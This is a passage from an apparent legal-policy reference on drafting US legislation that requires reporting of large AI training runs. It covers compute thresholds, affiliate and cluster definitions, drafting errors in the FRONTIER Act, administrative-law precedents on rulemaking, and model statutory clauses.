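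Adding "intends to use" would help, though intent can be hard to prove and can change. A developer might plan to stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then decide to continue. The 2024 Senate bill included anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which could cover ordering chips. A better core definition would cover a run that is under way and will pass the threshold if the developer completes it as planned. The Secretary could decide how to estimate the final count, perhaps from the developer's written plan or from how many chips it has reserved and for how long.

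### Affiliates and clusters

The July bill combines a developer's revenue and spending with those of its affiliates to determine the developer's tier. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that has one of two similar relationships through the same intermediary. Federal securities rules use a similar definition but cover control "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". The July definition omits the word "directly", so it seems to leave out the simplest case, in which one entity controls another without an intermediary.

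Suppose a parent company with $20 billion in revenue owns an AI laboratory that has spent $12 billion on development over three years but earned only $40 million. If the parent owns the laboratory through a holding company, the two are affiliates and the laboratory is a very large frontier developer. If the parent owns it directly, the two are not affiliates on a literal reading, and the laboratory is not even a large frontier developer because its own revenue is below $50 million.

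The bill does not define "control" either, and Congress should define it. Otherwise, a company could dispute whether a large minority investor with seats on its board is an affiliate. A court would expect Congress to have answered that question because it determines who has to comply.

For clusters, the best available text is the 2024 Senate bill, which defined a covered data center as "physically co-located machines" with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. The definition continued "including those connected" by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, so a judge would have to decide whether a fast network was a requirement or only an example. A company could also split its chips between sites. If it put 60,000 H100s in each of two nearby towns, neither site would reach the threshold, but together they would have a capacity of about 1.2 × 10²⁰, and the company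 could use both for one training run if the link between them was fast enough.

The number of chips needed to reach the capacity threshold depends on the number format. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a cluster would reach the threshold with about 100,000 chips under the first format or 50,000 under the second. Congress should set the capacity threshold and define a cluster as machines that one person can use together for a single run. The Secretary can then specify the number format and the network speed.

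The statute must also identify who reports. SB 1047 placed duties on a person who "operates a computing cluster", according to the California Legislature. That is sensible if operators must report only what they know. A cloud company knows where its chips are and who rents them, but often not what a customer is computing. When the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report on their activities, a technology trade group warned that the department risked exceeding its authority, according to WIRED's *The US Supreme Court Kneecapped US Cyber Strategy*.

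### Splitting a run to avoid reporting

A company that wants to stay below a threshold can divide its work among stages, subsidiaries or sites. It can also train four models with 3 × 10²⁵ operations each and merge them into one. The merged model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but the July bill refers to "the original training run", and this model came from four training runs.

Congress could forbid splitting a run "for the purpose of" avoiding a report. Banking law shows the weakness of relying on purpose alone. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law forbids customers from splitting transactions to avoid those reports. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino $160,000, bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from several banks. In 1994, the Supreme Court reversed his conviction 5–4 because the government had not proved he knew that splitting the payments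 was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year.

A counting rule avoids disputes about the developer's intent. If the statute adds together all the training whose results a model retains, the four runs count as one. The rule should also combine training done by affiliates. A ban on deliberate evasion could still be useful as a backup for methods the drafters did not foresee, but the threshold should not depend on it.

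### Drafting errors

Like the threshold clause, other parts of the July bill cite numbered definitions by letter. The definition of "frontier developer" depends on the technical specifications in "subsection (l)", but section 2 has no such subsection, and the one in section 4 is about annual reports to Congress. The provision that lets the Under Secretary define modifications cites (p) and (t). Each letter's place in the alphabet gives the right definition number. For example, "l" is the twelfth letter, and definition (12) is "frontier model". California's definitions are lettered, so the drafters may have adapted a lettered text and forgotten to update the references.

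The threshold is also easy to misprint. It appears as "10✖26" in an electronic copy of the July text and as "10º26" in one of the New York bill, probably because software garbled the exponent. If Congress enacted "10 times 26" by mistake, the threshold would be 260 operations, which almost any computer program would exceed. Trahan's office correctly gives 10²⁶ in its summary. The 2024 Senate bill avoided this risk by writing out all 26 zeros, though a typist can easily drop a group of three. The safest text gives the number in both words and digits.

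Courts correct some errors and leave others for Congress. In 1993, the Supreme Court decided that misplaced quotation marks in a 1916 banking law were a simple mistake and had not repealed the provision at issue. A judge would probably treat the lettered references and a garbled exponent the same way, since each has only one sensible correction.

In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court interpreted a provision of the Affordable Care Act that gave tax credits to people who bought health insurance through "an Exchange established by the State". The federal government ran the exchanges in 34 states, so a literal reading would have denied credits to millions of people. The Court allowed the credits by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged "more than a few examples of inartful drafting" in the act, including three sections numbered 1563. He found "established by the State"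 ambiguous when read with the rest of the act, and rejected the literal reading because it could have destroyed the insurance markets that Congress was trying to improve. Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that the Court was rewriting the law.

The Court did not defer to the tax agency in *King*, even though *Chevron* was still in force, because it thought Congress would have said so expressly if it wanted that agency to settle such an important question. A drafter therefore cannot count on the Secretary to repair a statute by regulation, because a judge will decide how to correct any faulty wording.

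Judges are less willing to supply missing words. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), Congress had apparently deleted a reference to debtors' attorneys from a bankruptcy law by accident, leaving an awkward sentence. The Supreme Court applied the sentence as written because it still had a workable meaning. The July bill's missing "intends to use" looks more like that case. So does the missing "directly" in the definition of an affiliate, although a judge might supply that word because it would make no sense to cover indirect owners but exempt direct ones. With penalties of up to $1 million a day, the judge might still hesitate to punish a company that had followed the literal text.

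Trahan's revised bill may correct some of these errors. She released a summary on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Anyone borrowing a definition should check it against the revised text and the official print of H.R. 9925.

### The cyber incident reporting law

The closest precedent for a delegated reporting duty is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires certain organizations to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, decide much of the law's coverage.

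The statute defines a "covered entity" as one in a critical infrastructure sector that also meets a definition the agency's director sets by rule. A 2013 presidential directive lists sixteen such sectors, including energy, health care and commercial facilities. Congress told the agency to base its description of covered entities on three things: how much harm disrupting an entity could cause to national security, the economy or public health and safety; how likely hackers are to attack it; and how much an attack on it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

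Congress gave more guidance on incidents. A covered incident must be "substantial", and the statute lists minimum conditions, such as a substantial loss of the confidentiality or availability of an information system. The agency must also consider how sophisticated the attack was and how many people it affected. The statute excludes some events, such as security tests that the system's owner requested. It also lists what a report must contain.

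In April 2024, CISA proposed to cover organizations in the sixteen sectors if they were too large to count as small businesses or met criteria specific to their sector. It estimated that the rule would reach 316,244 entities, whereas the 2024 compute reporting proposal would have reached at most 15 companies.

Businesses argued that the agency's definitions of a covered entity and a covered incident, and its list of required information, went further than Congress intended. Some cited *Loper Bright*. Sen. Gary Peters, whose committee had led the drafting of the law, called the proposal "overbroad" in a public comment. WIRED thought his objection significant because courts would look to congressional intent. I doubt it would matter much in court, since judges give little weight to what one legislator writes about a law after it passes. It mattered more as political pressure on the agency.

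The objection to the size test is stronger, because size is not among the three criteria. A large hotel company could qualify because hotels are commercial facilities, even if an attack on its booking system would endanger nobody. The agency answered that an attack on a larger organization tends to do more harm. A court would probably accept that Congress expressly delegated the definition, and then ask whether a size test was "based on" the criteria. The agency would have a respectable case, much better than if Congress had left "covered entity" undefined.

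The agency had to issue a final rule by October 2025. It missed the deadline, and the government then moved the target to May 2026.

A compute statute can avoid most of this trouble by setting a numerical threshold. Congress asked CISA to identify the important organizations within sixteen very large sectors. If Congress wrote a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into a compute statute, the Secretary would decide only how to count them. Jamil Jaffer, a former clerk to Justice Gorsuch, told WIRED that the more specific Congress is, the more likely a court is to agree with the agency's reading of the law.

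### Catch-all clauses

Drafters often end a list of required information with a catch-all, in case they have forgotten something. The July FRONTIER Act's list for incident reports ends with "any additional information required by the Under Secretary by regulation".

The catch-all is meant to give the Under Secretary flexibility, but it has no stated limit. She could use it to ask how thieves got into a company's network, since that plainly concerns the incident. If she asked for the operation count of every model the company had trained, the company would probably defeat the demand in court with the argument made against the herring-boat rule, that a catch-all covers only things like those already listed.

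The 2024 Senate bill used a similar clause for companies that sell advanced chips or cloud computing to foreign customers. It would have required them to collect each customer's name, internet address, location and ownership, and "such other information" as two officials considered appropriate. The list suggests that the extra information should help identify the customer, so a demand for the customer's training data would be hard to defend.

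A limited catch-all would let the Secretary require "any other fact about the amount, location, ownership or use of computing power that the Secretary finds necessary to check a report". She might discover, for example, that she could check reported operation counts against electricity use. This wording would let her require electricity records but not the results of safety tests. Without a catch-all, she would have to ask Congress for a new law whenever she needed another fact, which would be too rigid for a technical program.

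### A model definition

The model grant of authority lets the Secretary define "training run" and "cluster", and the definitions below supply the core of both terms. A company that modifies an unrelated company's model counts the earlier operations only if its own work reaches a tenth of the threshold (the one-tenth figure is a placeholder). The small firm that fine-tuned a model on legal documents would not report, but the company that added 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ would.

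> **Model definitions clause written for this reference**
>
> In this Act:
>
> (1) OPERATION.—The term "operation" means one integer or floating-point arithmetic operation. A multiplication followed by an addition is two operations. The Secretary shall by regulation prescribe how to count repeated operations and operations on numbers of different lengths.
>
> (2) TRAINING RUN.—The term "training run" means all computation that sets or adjusts the internal numbers of an artificial intelligence model, as the Secretary further defines by regulation. The term—
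>
> (A) includes every stage of training whose results the model retains;
>
> (B) includes generating and scoring a model's attempts during reinforcement learning; and
>
> (C) does not include the ordinary use of a finished model.
>
> (3) COVERED TRAINING RUN.—The term "covered training run" means a training run that—
>
> (A) has used more than ten to the twenty-sixth power (100,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000) operations; or
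>
> (B) is under way and will use more than that number if the developer completes it as planned, as estimated by a method the Secretary prescribes by regulation.
>
> (4) DEVELOPER.—The term "developer" means a person who directs a training run, alone or with others. A person who only supplies computing power is not a developer.
>
> (5) MODIFIED MODELS.—A developer that modifies a model trained by a person who is not its affiliate shall count that person's operations only if the developer's own operations are at least one-tenth of the threshold in paragraph (3).
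>
> (6) AFFILIATE.—The term "affiliate" means a person that directly or indirectly controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another person. Control means the power to direct a person's management, and a majority of voting rights is conclusive proof of control. A developer shall count its affiliates' operations as its own.
>
> (7) CLUSTER.—The term "cluster" means machines, at one or more sites, that one person can use together for a single training run, as the Secretary further defines by regulation.
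>
> (8) COVERED CLUSTER.—The term "covered cluster" means a cluster with a theoretical peak speed above ten to the twentieth power (100,000,000,000,000,000,000) operations per second, measured in the number format the Secretary prescribes by regulation.
>
> (9) OPERATOR.—The term "operator" means a person who controls access to the machines in a cluster.

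## Rulemaking procedures and the record behind a rule

The model definitions leave several technical choices to the Secretary of Commerce, such as how to count repeated operations. Even if the statute expressly delegates a choice, a judge can reject it if the Secretary skipped a required step or explained the choice badly. Congress can affect that risk by prescribing the steps, the time allowed and the documents a court will review.

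An agency writing a rule has to stay within its legal authority, establish the facts and choose a policy. *Loper Bright* ended deference only on the first of these, as Dudley (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Prepared Statement of Susan E. Dudley*. Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, expects that agencies that can no longer defend a policy as a reading of the law may defend it as science, even when science cannot settle the matter. Experiments can give a rough range for how much compute a dangerous ability takes, but they cannot show how many harmless training runs the government should hear about to avoid missing a dangerous one.

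Dudley would have Congress require agencies to publish their data and assumptions, with a range of estimates. Doing so also helps an agency defend its rule in court. One good contrary study undermines the Secretary's explanation if she claimed that engineering proves a threshold correct, but it may have no effect if she gave the range and explained why she chose the cautious end.

### What a judge looks for

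The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977, the Transportation Department required new cars to have airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically, and it expected 60 percent to have airbags. By 1981, carmakers planned to install automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts. The department's highway safety agency repealed the requirement because the belts might save few lives. The Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary, in part because the agency had never considered requiring airbags, the obvious alternative.

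Under *State Farm*, a rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence. It also fails if the explanation is too implausible to attribute to agency expertise. A rule that counts recomputed operations could fail if the Secretary adopted it to favor one chipmaker or ignored evidence that developers cannot measure recomputation reliably.

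The agency can issue a rule without perfect data. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to relax its limits on owning several broadcast stations and newspapers in one market. The commission had little evidence about how the change would affect women and minority owners. It had asked the public for better data and received little, and the APA does not generally require an agency to commission its own studies. A compute agency would start in a similar position, since developers publish few exact operation counts.

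But the reason an agency gives must be the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce had added a citizenship question to the census, supposedly to help the Justice Department enforce voting rights. The Court thought the evidence could have supported the question, but it rejected the decision by five votes to four because documents showed that the Secretary had wanted the question from the start and had looked for an agency to request it. The Commerce Department would probably write the compute rule too. If its internal emails described the reports as groundwork for a licensing system, a public explanation that they were meant to monitor national security risks would be vulnerable in court.

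### Answering comments

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how one neglected comment can stop a large rule. The EPA had written a single plan to cut ozone-forming pollution in 23 states that lacked adequate plans of their own. It set the required controls at the point where further spending across all 23 states would bring little improvement. Commenters asked whether the same controls would still make sense if some states dropped out. Courts then blocked the EPA from replacing the plans of 12 states, which accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions at issue. The EPA replied mainly that the rule's parts were severable, so the rule could continue in the remaining states.

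The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan because the EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer. The fact that the plan could apply to fewer states did not explain why its requirements were still right for them. Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that nobody had raised the objection clearly during the comment period, and that the EPA's method did not depend on the number of states. The ruling was temporary and came before any court had fully reviewed the plan, but lower courts have to take its reasoning seriously.

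A compute rule could have the same weakness. If a court blocked data-center operators' duty to report, officials could no longer check developers' reports against the operators' reports, and developers would question whether their own were still useful. The Secretary should explain in the final rule why they would be, perhaps because she could check developers' figures against electricity use instead. Simply declaring the two duties severable would not be enough.

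The agency must answer only those comments that, if true, would be a reason to change the rule. For example, it must answer a comment showing that the counting formula doubles some developers' totals, but not one saying that AI is overhyped. When many people make the same point, the agency can answer them all with one good response.

### Notice and changes of position

Companies can comment usefully only if they know what the agency is relying on. Since a 1973 case about cement plants, the federal appeals court in Washington has generally required agencies to disclose important technical studies in time for comment. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, argued in 2008 that this requirement has no basis in the APA's text, so courts may abandon it. A reporting statute can remove this doubt by explicitly requiring the agency to disclose those studies.

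An agency may also change its position after telling companies what to expect. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration had refused to let two companies sell flavored e-cigarette liquids. The companies argued that it had demanded different evidence from what its guidance called for. The Supreme Court asked whether the agency had changed its position and, if so, whether it had acknowledged the change, given good reasons for it, and considered companies that had relied on the old position. It unanimously found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance on scientific evidence. The agency had also called the companies' marketing plans critical and then not read them, and the Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether that mistake mattered.

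Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency does not have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain the change more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or upsets serious reliance on the old one. The department should therefore be careful with early guidance on compute reports. If its website told developers to leave out recomputed operations and the final rule counted them, the Secretary would have to acknowledge the change and consider developers who had planned their runs around the earlier advice.

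### How far courts defer on technical questions

Government lawyers will cite *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defend almost any technical choice. In that case, a federal board had published a 3,600-page environmental report on a new 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. An appeals court found the report inadequate because it included too little about the extra drilling and refining the line might cause. All eight participating justices disagreed with the appeals court. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to give agencies substantial deference on how detailed such a report must be and how far beyond the project its analysis must extend.

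The decision is a limited precedent for compute reporting because the environmental law at issue requires an agency to study a project's effects but does not dictate what it then decides, whereas a reporting rule imposes duties on companies. But Kavanaugh also described arbitrary-and-capricious review more broadly, as a check on whether an agency's choice was reasonable and reasonably explained. That passage should help the Secretary defend a choice between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. It would help much less if she had ignored a serious comment about the choice, since *Seven County* did not overrule *Ohio*.

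### A statute that defines its own record

The APA requires a court to review "the whole record" but does not list what belongs in it, so parties can spend months arguing about whether the agency left out an embarrassing study or an internal email. Congress avoided much of this for many of the EPA's air rules by adding section 307(d) to the Clean Air Act in 1977. For those rules, the section replaces most of the APA's rulemaking provisions.

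Under section 307(d), the EPA must open a public file, called a docket, by the day it proposes a rule. The proposal must summarize the data, how the agency obtained and analyzed them, and the main legal interpretations and policy considerations. The EPA must put everything the proposal relies on in the docket that same day. It must accept oral and written comments, then keep the docket open for 30 more days for rebuttals. The final rule must explain any major changes and answer every significant comment. The EPA may not base the final rule on anything missing from the docket.

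Section 307(d) also defines the record for judicial review. Drafts that the EPA sends to the White House, and other agencies' comments on them, go in the public docket but not in the record. The public can see how the rule changed, but the court judges the EPA's final reasoning, not the drafts. In court, challengers may raise only objections that someone made "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period, unless doing so then was impracticable. Barrett's dissent in *Ohio* relied on this provision. It does not guarantee that the agency will win, but it gives companies a reason to point out a defect while the agency can still fix it.

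Congress should not copy section 307(d) unchanged into a compute statute. Its ban on relying on anything outside the public docket would exclude the most useful evidence, such as a developer's actual operation counts or an intelligence report about stolen model weights.

### Steps Congress can require or waive

The U.S. House of Representatives' July version of the FRONTIER Act requires notice and comment for every regulation, a process that comes from section 553 of the APA. Section 553 also lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause" if the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and the July bill does not remove that exception.

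Agencies often use the good cause exception to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterward. Courts read the exception narrowly, and a tight statutory deadline alone is often not enough. Congress can also authorize interim final rules by statute. In *Asiana Airlines v. FAA* (1998), the D.C. Circuit allowed the FAA to set fees by interim final rule because Congress had specified that sequence in the statute. The wording must be clear, because under the APA later laws change its procedures only if they do so expressly.

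An interim rule still needs a record, and the agency has to write the rule before hearing from the people who know most about the subject. For compute, the better shortcut is for the statute itself to require a simple first report. Until the full rule is ready, developers could report the dates of each run and its operation count, using any reasonable counting method they disclose. The first reports would not be perfectly comparable, but the agency would learn from them how methods differ, which is evidence it needs for the full rule.

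#### Consultation

Congress may want the Secretary to hear from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or the government's measurement experts. If the statute only tells the Secretary to "consult" them, opponents could sue over whether one meeting was enough, or whether the other agency had to agree. For emergency orders, the July bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary but does not require the Under Secretary's concurrence. A compute statute should include a similar provision and a time limit, so that an agency that doesn't respond cannot delay the rule.

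#### Cost analysis

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the EPA estimated that its power-plant rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and bring direct benefits of only $4 million to $6 million. Its analysis also showed total benefits of at least $37 billion a year, mostly because the same equipment would reduce other pollutants. The Court refused to uphold the rule on the basis of that analysis because it had played no part in the decision to regulate. The majority required the agency to consider cost before deciding whether to regulate, but did not require a formal comparison in dollars.

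Presidents of both parties have required more than that by executive order, but companies cannot enforce those orders in court. Dudley would put the duty to compare costs and benefits into statute. The senators' working group on *Loper Bright* would go further, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, and have Congress do the cost-benefit analysis itself and include it in the bill's text. Congress could do this for the main duty by deciding that reports of 10²⁶-operation runs are worth the burden, but it cannot do it for thresholds and forms that the Secretary has yet to write.

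A statutory duty to analyze costs gives challengers another ground for attacking a rule. The law requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider a rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. In 2011, the appeals court in Washington relied on that duty to strike down a rule helping shareholders nominate company directors, because it found the commission's economic analysis inadequate. The benefits of a compute report are especially hard to price, since nobody can say how much it is worth to learn of a dangerous training run a month earlier. Congress should require the Secretary to estimate reporting costs and explain in writing why they are justified, and should state that the Secretary need not express the benefits in money.

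#### Written findings and periodic review

The July bill's emergency-order section requires the Secretary to state in writing the facts behind each finding and the main reasons for it. If the department has published methods that bear on the risk, then before making the finding she must attach a technical assessment that applies them. The bill requires less for ordinary rules. A short written finding would be useful whenever the Secretary changes a compute threshold, because a judge could then find the explanation in one place.

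The bill also requires a review of the rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. That is too often for a compute rule, because a careful revision takes about a year and the next review would start before companies had used the new form. A review every three years would be more sensible, with a separate power to fix urgent problems sooner. Dudley suggests that agencies choose measures of success when they first write a rule. For compute, the Secretary could track how many unreported runs her staff found by comparing operators' and developers' reports. If they found none in three years, that could mean either that companies were complying or that the check did not work, and she would need to find out which.

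### Whether 180 days is enough

The July bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules. They cover safety frameworks, the licensing of private verifiers, and the criteria for deciding when a developer has modified a model or framework enough to trigger new duties. The Under Secretary must also set up systems for receiving confidential reports. The office does not exist yet, and the bill creates it only through a definition, without giving it money or special hiring power.

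Under a 1993 executive order, the White House may take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one. The order also recommends at least 60 days for comments in most cases. Together these steps can take 240 days, which would exceed a 180-day deadline even without time for drafting. A faster schedule would allow 60 days to draft the proposal, 15 for White House review, 30 for comments, 60 to answer them and 15 for a second review. This schedule would take the full 180 days, so it would work only if the office had staff on the first day and no step ran late.

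Experience suggests that the July bill's six-month deadline would not work. The Bureau of Industry and Security took more than ten months after President Biden's order to publish a fairly short proposal for compute reports, and it had not finished the rule four months after that. For the 2022 cyber incident law, Congress allowed 24 months for a proposal and 18 more for a final rule, seven times as long as the July bill allows, and the agency still missed the deadline. The Clean Air Act also allows more time. If another provision requires a final rule less than six months after the proposal, section 307(d) lets the EPA take the full six months when it needs them to hear from the public and respond. The July bill's six months must also cover writing the proposal.

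A late rule is usually still valid. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld decisions that a federal official had made after a statutory deadline, because Congress had not said that missing it would end his authority. If someone asks a court to order an overdue rule, the judge will normally set a new schedule. An agency's lawyers will often advise it to miss a 180-day deadline rather than publish with half the comments unanswered, because a court could then strike down the whole rule.

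The July bill requires large developers to have a safety framework in place one year after enactment, whether or not the rules exist, so late rules would leave them less time to adapt their frameworks. They would have about six months if the Under Secretary finished the rules on day 180, but five weeks if she finished on day 330. The outside verification duty is better timed, because it begins a year after she licenses the first verifier with capacity to take a client.

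Delaying every requirement would be the opposite mistake. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect its biggest problem, although the Act's emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately. A compute statute can start early and still allow time for a proper record. The simple statutory reports could begin after 90 days, while the Secretary takes six months to propose the full rule and six more to finish it, with one short extension if she publishes her reasons. That is still quick for a new program, but the rule would cover only one main subject and draw perhaps a few dozen serious comments.

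### Evidence that the public cannot see

A compute agency will often hold evidence that it cannot publish. For example, it might want to lower a threshold because a foreign government had trained a dangerous model with unexpectedly few operations, but its source could be classified. The figures it relied on from American developers' reports could also be trade secrets.

Publishing an average does not always protect a company. If two developers together reported 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and one of them used 3 × 10²⁶, it can subtract to find the other's total. Because there are so few companies at the top of the industry, the agency may have to publish ranges in the public docket and keep the exact figures in a sealed part of the record.

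Courts regularly handle trade secrets through protective orders, which let a challenger's outside lawyers and experts see a rival's figures but forbid them to share those figures with their client. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authorization, so the statute should expressly allow disclosure under such orders.

Classified evidence raises a harder problem because the challenger's lawyers may not be able to see it. The law on designating foreign terrorist organizations lets the government show a judge classified material without the other side present. Congress could allow the same here, but judges dislike deciding cases on evidence that one party cannot answer. In the 2025 case over the law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, the government offered the Supreme Court classified evidence. The Court upheld the law without using that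 evidence, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased that the Court had not considered it. The Secretary should therefore make the public part of the record strong enough to support the rule alone whenever possible, and give challengers an unclassified summary of the classified part.

When a developer asks for a hearing on a provisional emergency order, the July bill requires the Secretary to give it "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill makes no exception for classified material, although it allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. If an official learned from an intelligence source that someone was about to steal a model, the official would have to reveal that information to the developer or justify the order without it. Some developers employ people with security clearances, but a statute should not assume that all of them do.

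The July bill also protects companies' information unevenly. It exempts verifiers' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents, but the exemption covers only material that companies provide under section 5. The incident reports and risk summaries in section 4 would depend on the Act's general protection for confidential business information. A 2009 amendment to the Act also requires any later exemption of this kind to cite paragraph (b)(3) specifically, and the bill cites only the section containing that paragraph. In disputes over gun-tracing data, the Ninth Circuit enforced the citation requirement, while the Second Circuit held that a later Congress was not bound by it. Adding "(b)(3)" to the bill's citation would avoid the question.

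### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before it asks "ten or more persons" identical questions. An approved form carries a control number, and each approval lasts at most three years. If the form has no valid number, nobody can be punished for ignoring it. A company can raise this defense at any time, even after the agency has started penalty proceedings.

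An agency would be taking a risk if it assumed that the Act does not apply to a compute rule because the rule might cover only six or eight developers. OMB's regulations treat any reporting requirement in "a rule of general applicability" as involving ten or more persons, however many companies meet the threshold at the time. Sending letters to named companies instead might not avoid the Act, because OMB presumes that letters sent to all or most of an industry involve at least ten persons, though the agency can try to show otherwise.

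After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently whether OMB has read the statute correctly. The agency could argue that six respondents are fewer than ten. A company that wanted the defense would answer that the rule applies to anyone who crosses the compute threshold, so nobody can know the number in advance. It could also count subsidiaries separately, since each corporation is a legal person, and add data-center operators if they received the same questions. The agency would want this settled before a penalty case, with up to $1 million a day at stake.

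The effect of a missing control number also depends on whether a statute or a regulation imposes the duty. In 1989, the Ninth Circuit reversed miners' convictions for failing to file plans, because the Forest Service regulation that required the plans lacked a valid control number. Two years later, the same court upheld a man's conviction for not filing tax returns, reasoning that Congress had imposed that duty by statute and that the Paperwork Reduction Act does not let OMB cancel a duty Congress created. If a compute statute itself requires developers to report each covered run, a missing number probably would not excuse them from that duty, but they might still refuse to provide details that only the Secretary's rule requires.

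The July FRONTIER Act does not mention the Paperwork Reduction Act. The 2022 cyber incident law exempts its reporting program from that Act's approval process but not from its section on penalties, which gives a company some room to argue that a form without an OMB control number still cannot be enforced. Congress should exempt compute reports from the whole Act. OMB's review is useful when a form goes to thousands of small businesses, but with a handful of very large companies it is more likely that the agency will forget to renew the approval after three years, making the reports optional.

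### What congressional findings add

Many bills open with findings, which are statements of fact that Congress offers as reasons for the law. The July FRONTIER Act has none. Congress could use findings in a compute statute to explain why operation counts are useful and why voluntary disclosure has not been enough. A judge choosing between two readings of "training run" might prefer the one that fits those reasons. If a developer raised a constitutional claim, the findings would also show what Congress was trying to achieve.

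Congress's findings do not give the agency power, and they cannot replace the agency's own record. A finding that large training runs can endanger national security does not explain why the Secretary chose one counting method over another. Courts may also disagree with Congress about the facts. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a federal abortion law but said some of the law's findings were wrong.

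A careless legislative finding can narrow a law. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 began with a finding that about 43 million Americans had disabilities. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), two pilots whose glasses corrected their poor eyesight claimed the Act's protection. The Supreme Court ruled against them partly because counting everyone with a correctable condition would have put the total far above 43 million. Congress broadened the Act in 2008. If a compute statute began by finding that "about ten companies" train models on this scale, an eleventh could cite that number to argue that the law doesn't cover it. Findings should describe the problem and leave out figures that will soon be out of date.

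### Repealing the rule

A final rule under a new statute would be harder to remove than the 2024 proposal, which President Trump ended by revoking an executive order. In *State Farm*, a case about a repeal, the Court required the same kind of reasoning for repealing a rule as for adopting one. In 2020, the Court set aside the first Trump administration's attempt to end a program that protected some young immigrants from deportation, because the department responsible had not considered keeping part of the program or how much people relied on it.

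A Secretary who wanted to end compute reporting would have to propose repealing the rule, answer comments and explain why the earlier findings no longer held. She might have good reasons, such as evidence that compute no longer tracked a model's abilities. If Congress had written that she "shall" issue reporting rules, she would also need a replacement rule.

Some officials may try to repeal a reporting rule without notice and comment. In April 2025, Trump issued a memorandum telling agencies to review their rules and repeal unlawful ones, and directing them to skip notice and comment where they could claim good cause. Dudley cites the memorandum as part of the executive branch's response to *Loper Bright*. Congress can keep agencies from repealing compute reporting rules this way by making the good-cause exception unavailable for repeals. Congress can also cancel a rule itself, without a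 record, by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act soon after the agency issues the rule. The agency may not then adopt a substantially similar rule without new legislation.

### A model procedure clause

The clause below borrows the docket and the rule on late objections from section 307(d), but adds a confidential part to the record. It also requires simple reports while the Secretary writes the full rule. The time periods are placeholders. Subsection (b)(3) confirms that a late rule is valid, but does not stop anyone from asking a court to order an overdue rule.

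> **Model clause written for this reference: procedure and record**
>
> (a) RULEMAKING.—The Secretary shall issue, amend and repeal regulations under this Act in accordance with section 553 of title 5, United States Code. The good-cause exception in section 553(b)(B) does not apply to a repeal.
>
> (b) DEADLINES.—
>
> (1) The Secretary shall propose the first regulations within 180 days after enactment, allow at least 45 days for comment, and issue final regulations within 180 days after the proposal.
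>
> (2) The Secretary may extend each deadline once, by up to 90 days, by publishing the reasons.
>
> (3) Missing a deadline does not end the Secretary's authority to issue a regulation.
>
> (c) FIRST REPORTS.—Beginning 90 days after enactment and until the first regulations take effect, a developer shall report each quarter the dates of each covered training run and the number of operations used, counted by any reasonable method the developer describes.
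>
> (d) DOCKET.—The Secretary shall place in a public docket—
>
> (1) with each proposal, the data, methods and assumptions on which it relies; and
>
> (2) with each final regulation, an answer to every significant comment, an estimate of the cost of reporting, and the reasons the cost is justified. The Secretary need not express benefits in money.
>
> (e) CONSULTATION.—The Secretary shall give the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to comment on each proposal. The Secretary does not need their agreement.
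>
> (f) RECORD.—The record for judicial review consists of the public docket, all comments, and a confidential annex containing any classified information or trade secrets on which the Secretary relied. A court may not consider an objection that no person raised with reasonable specificity during the comment period, unless raising it then was impracticable.
>
> (g) CONFIDENTIAL ANNEX.—
>
> (1) The court may examine classified information in private and without the other parties. The Secretary shall give those parties an unclassified summary to the extent national security permits.
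>
> (2) The Secretary shall disclose trade secrets to the other parties' outside counsel and experts under a protective order.
>
> (h) PUBLIC REQUESTS.—Reports under this Act are exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code.
>
> (i) PAPERWORK.—Subchapter I of chapter 35 of title 44, United States Code, does not apply to the collection of information under this Act.
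>
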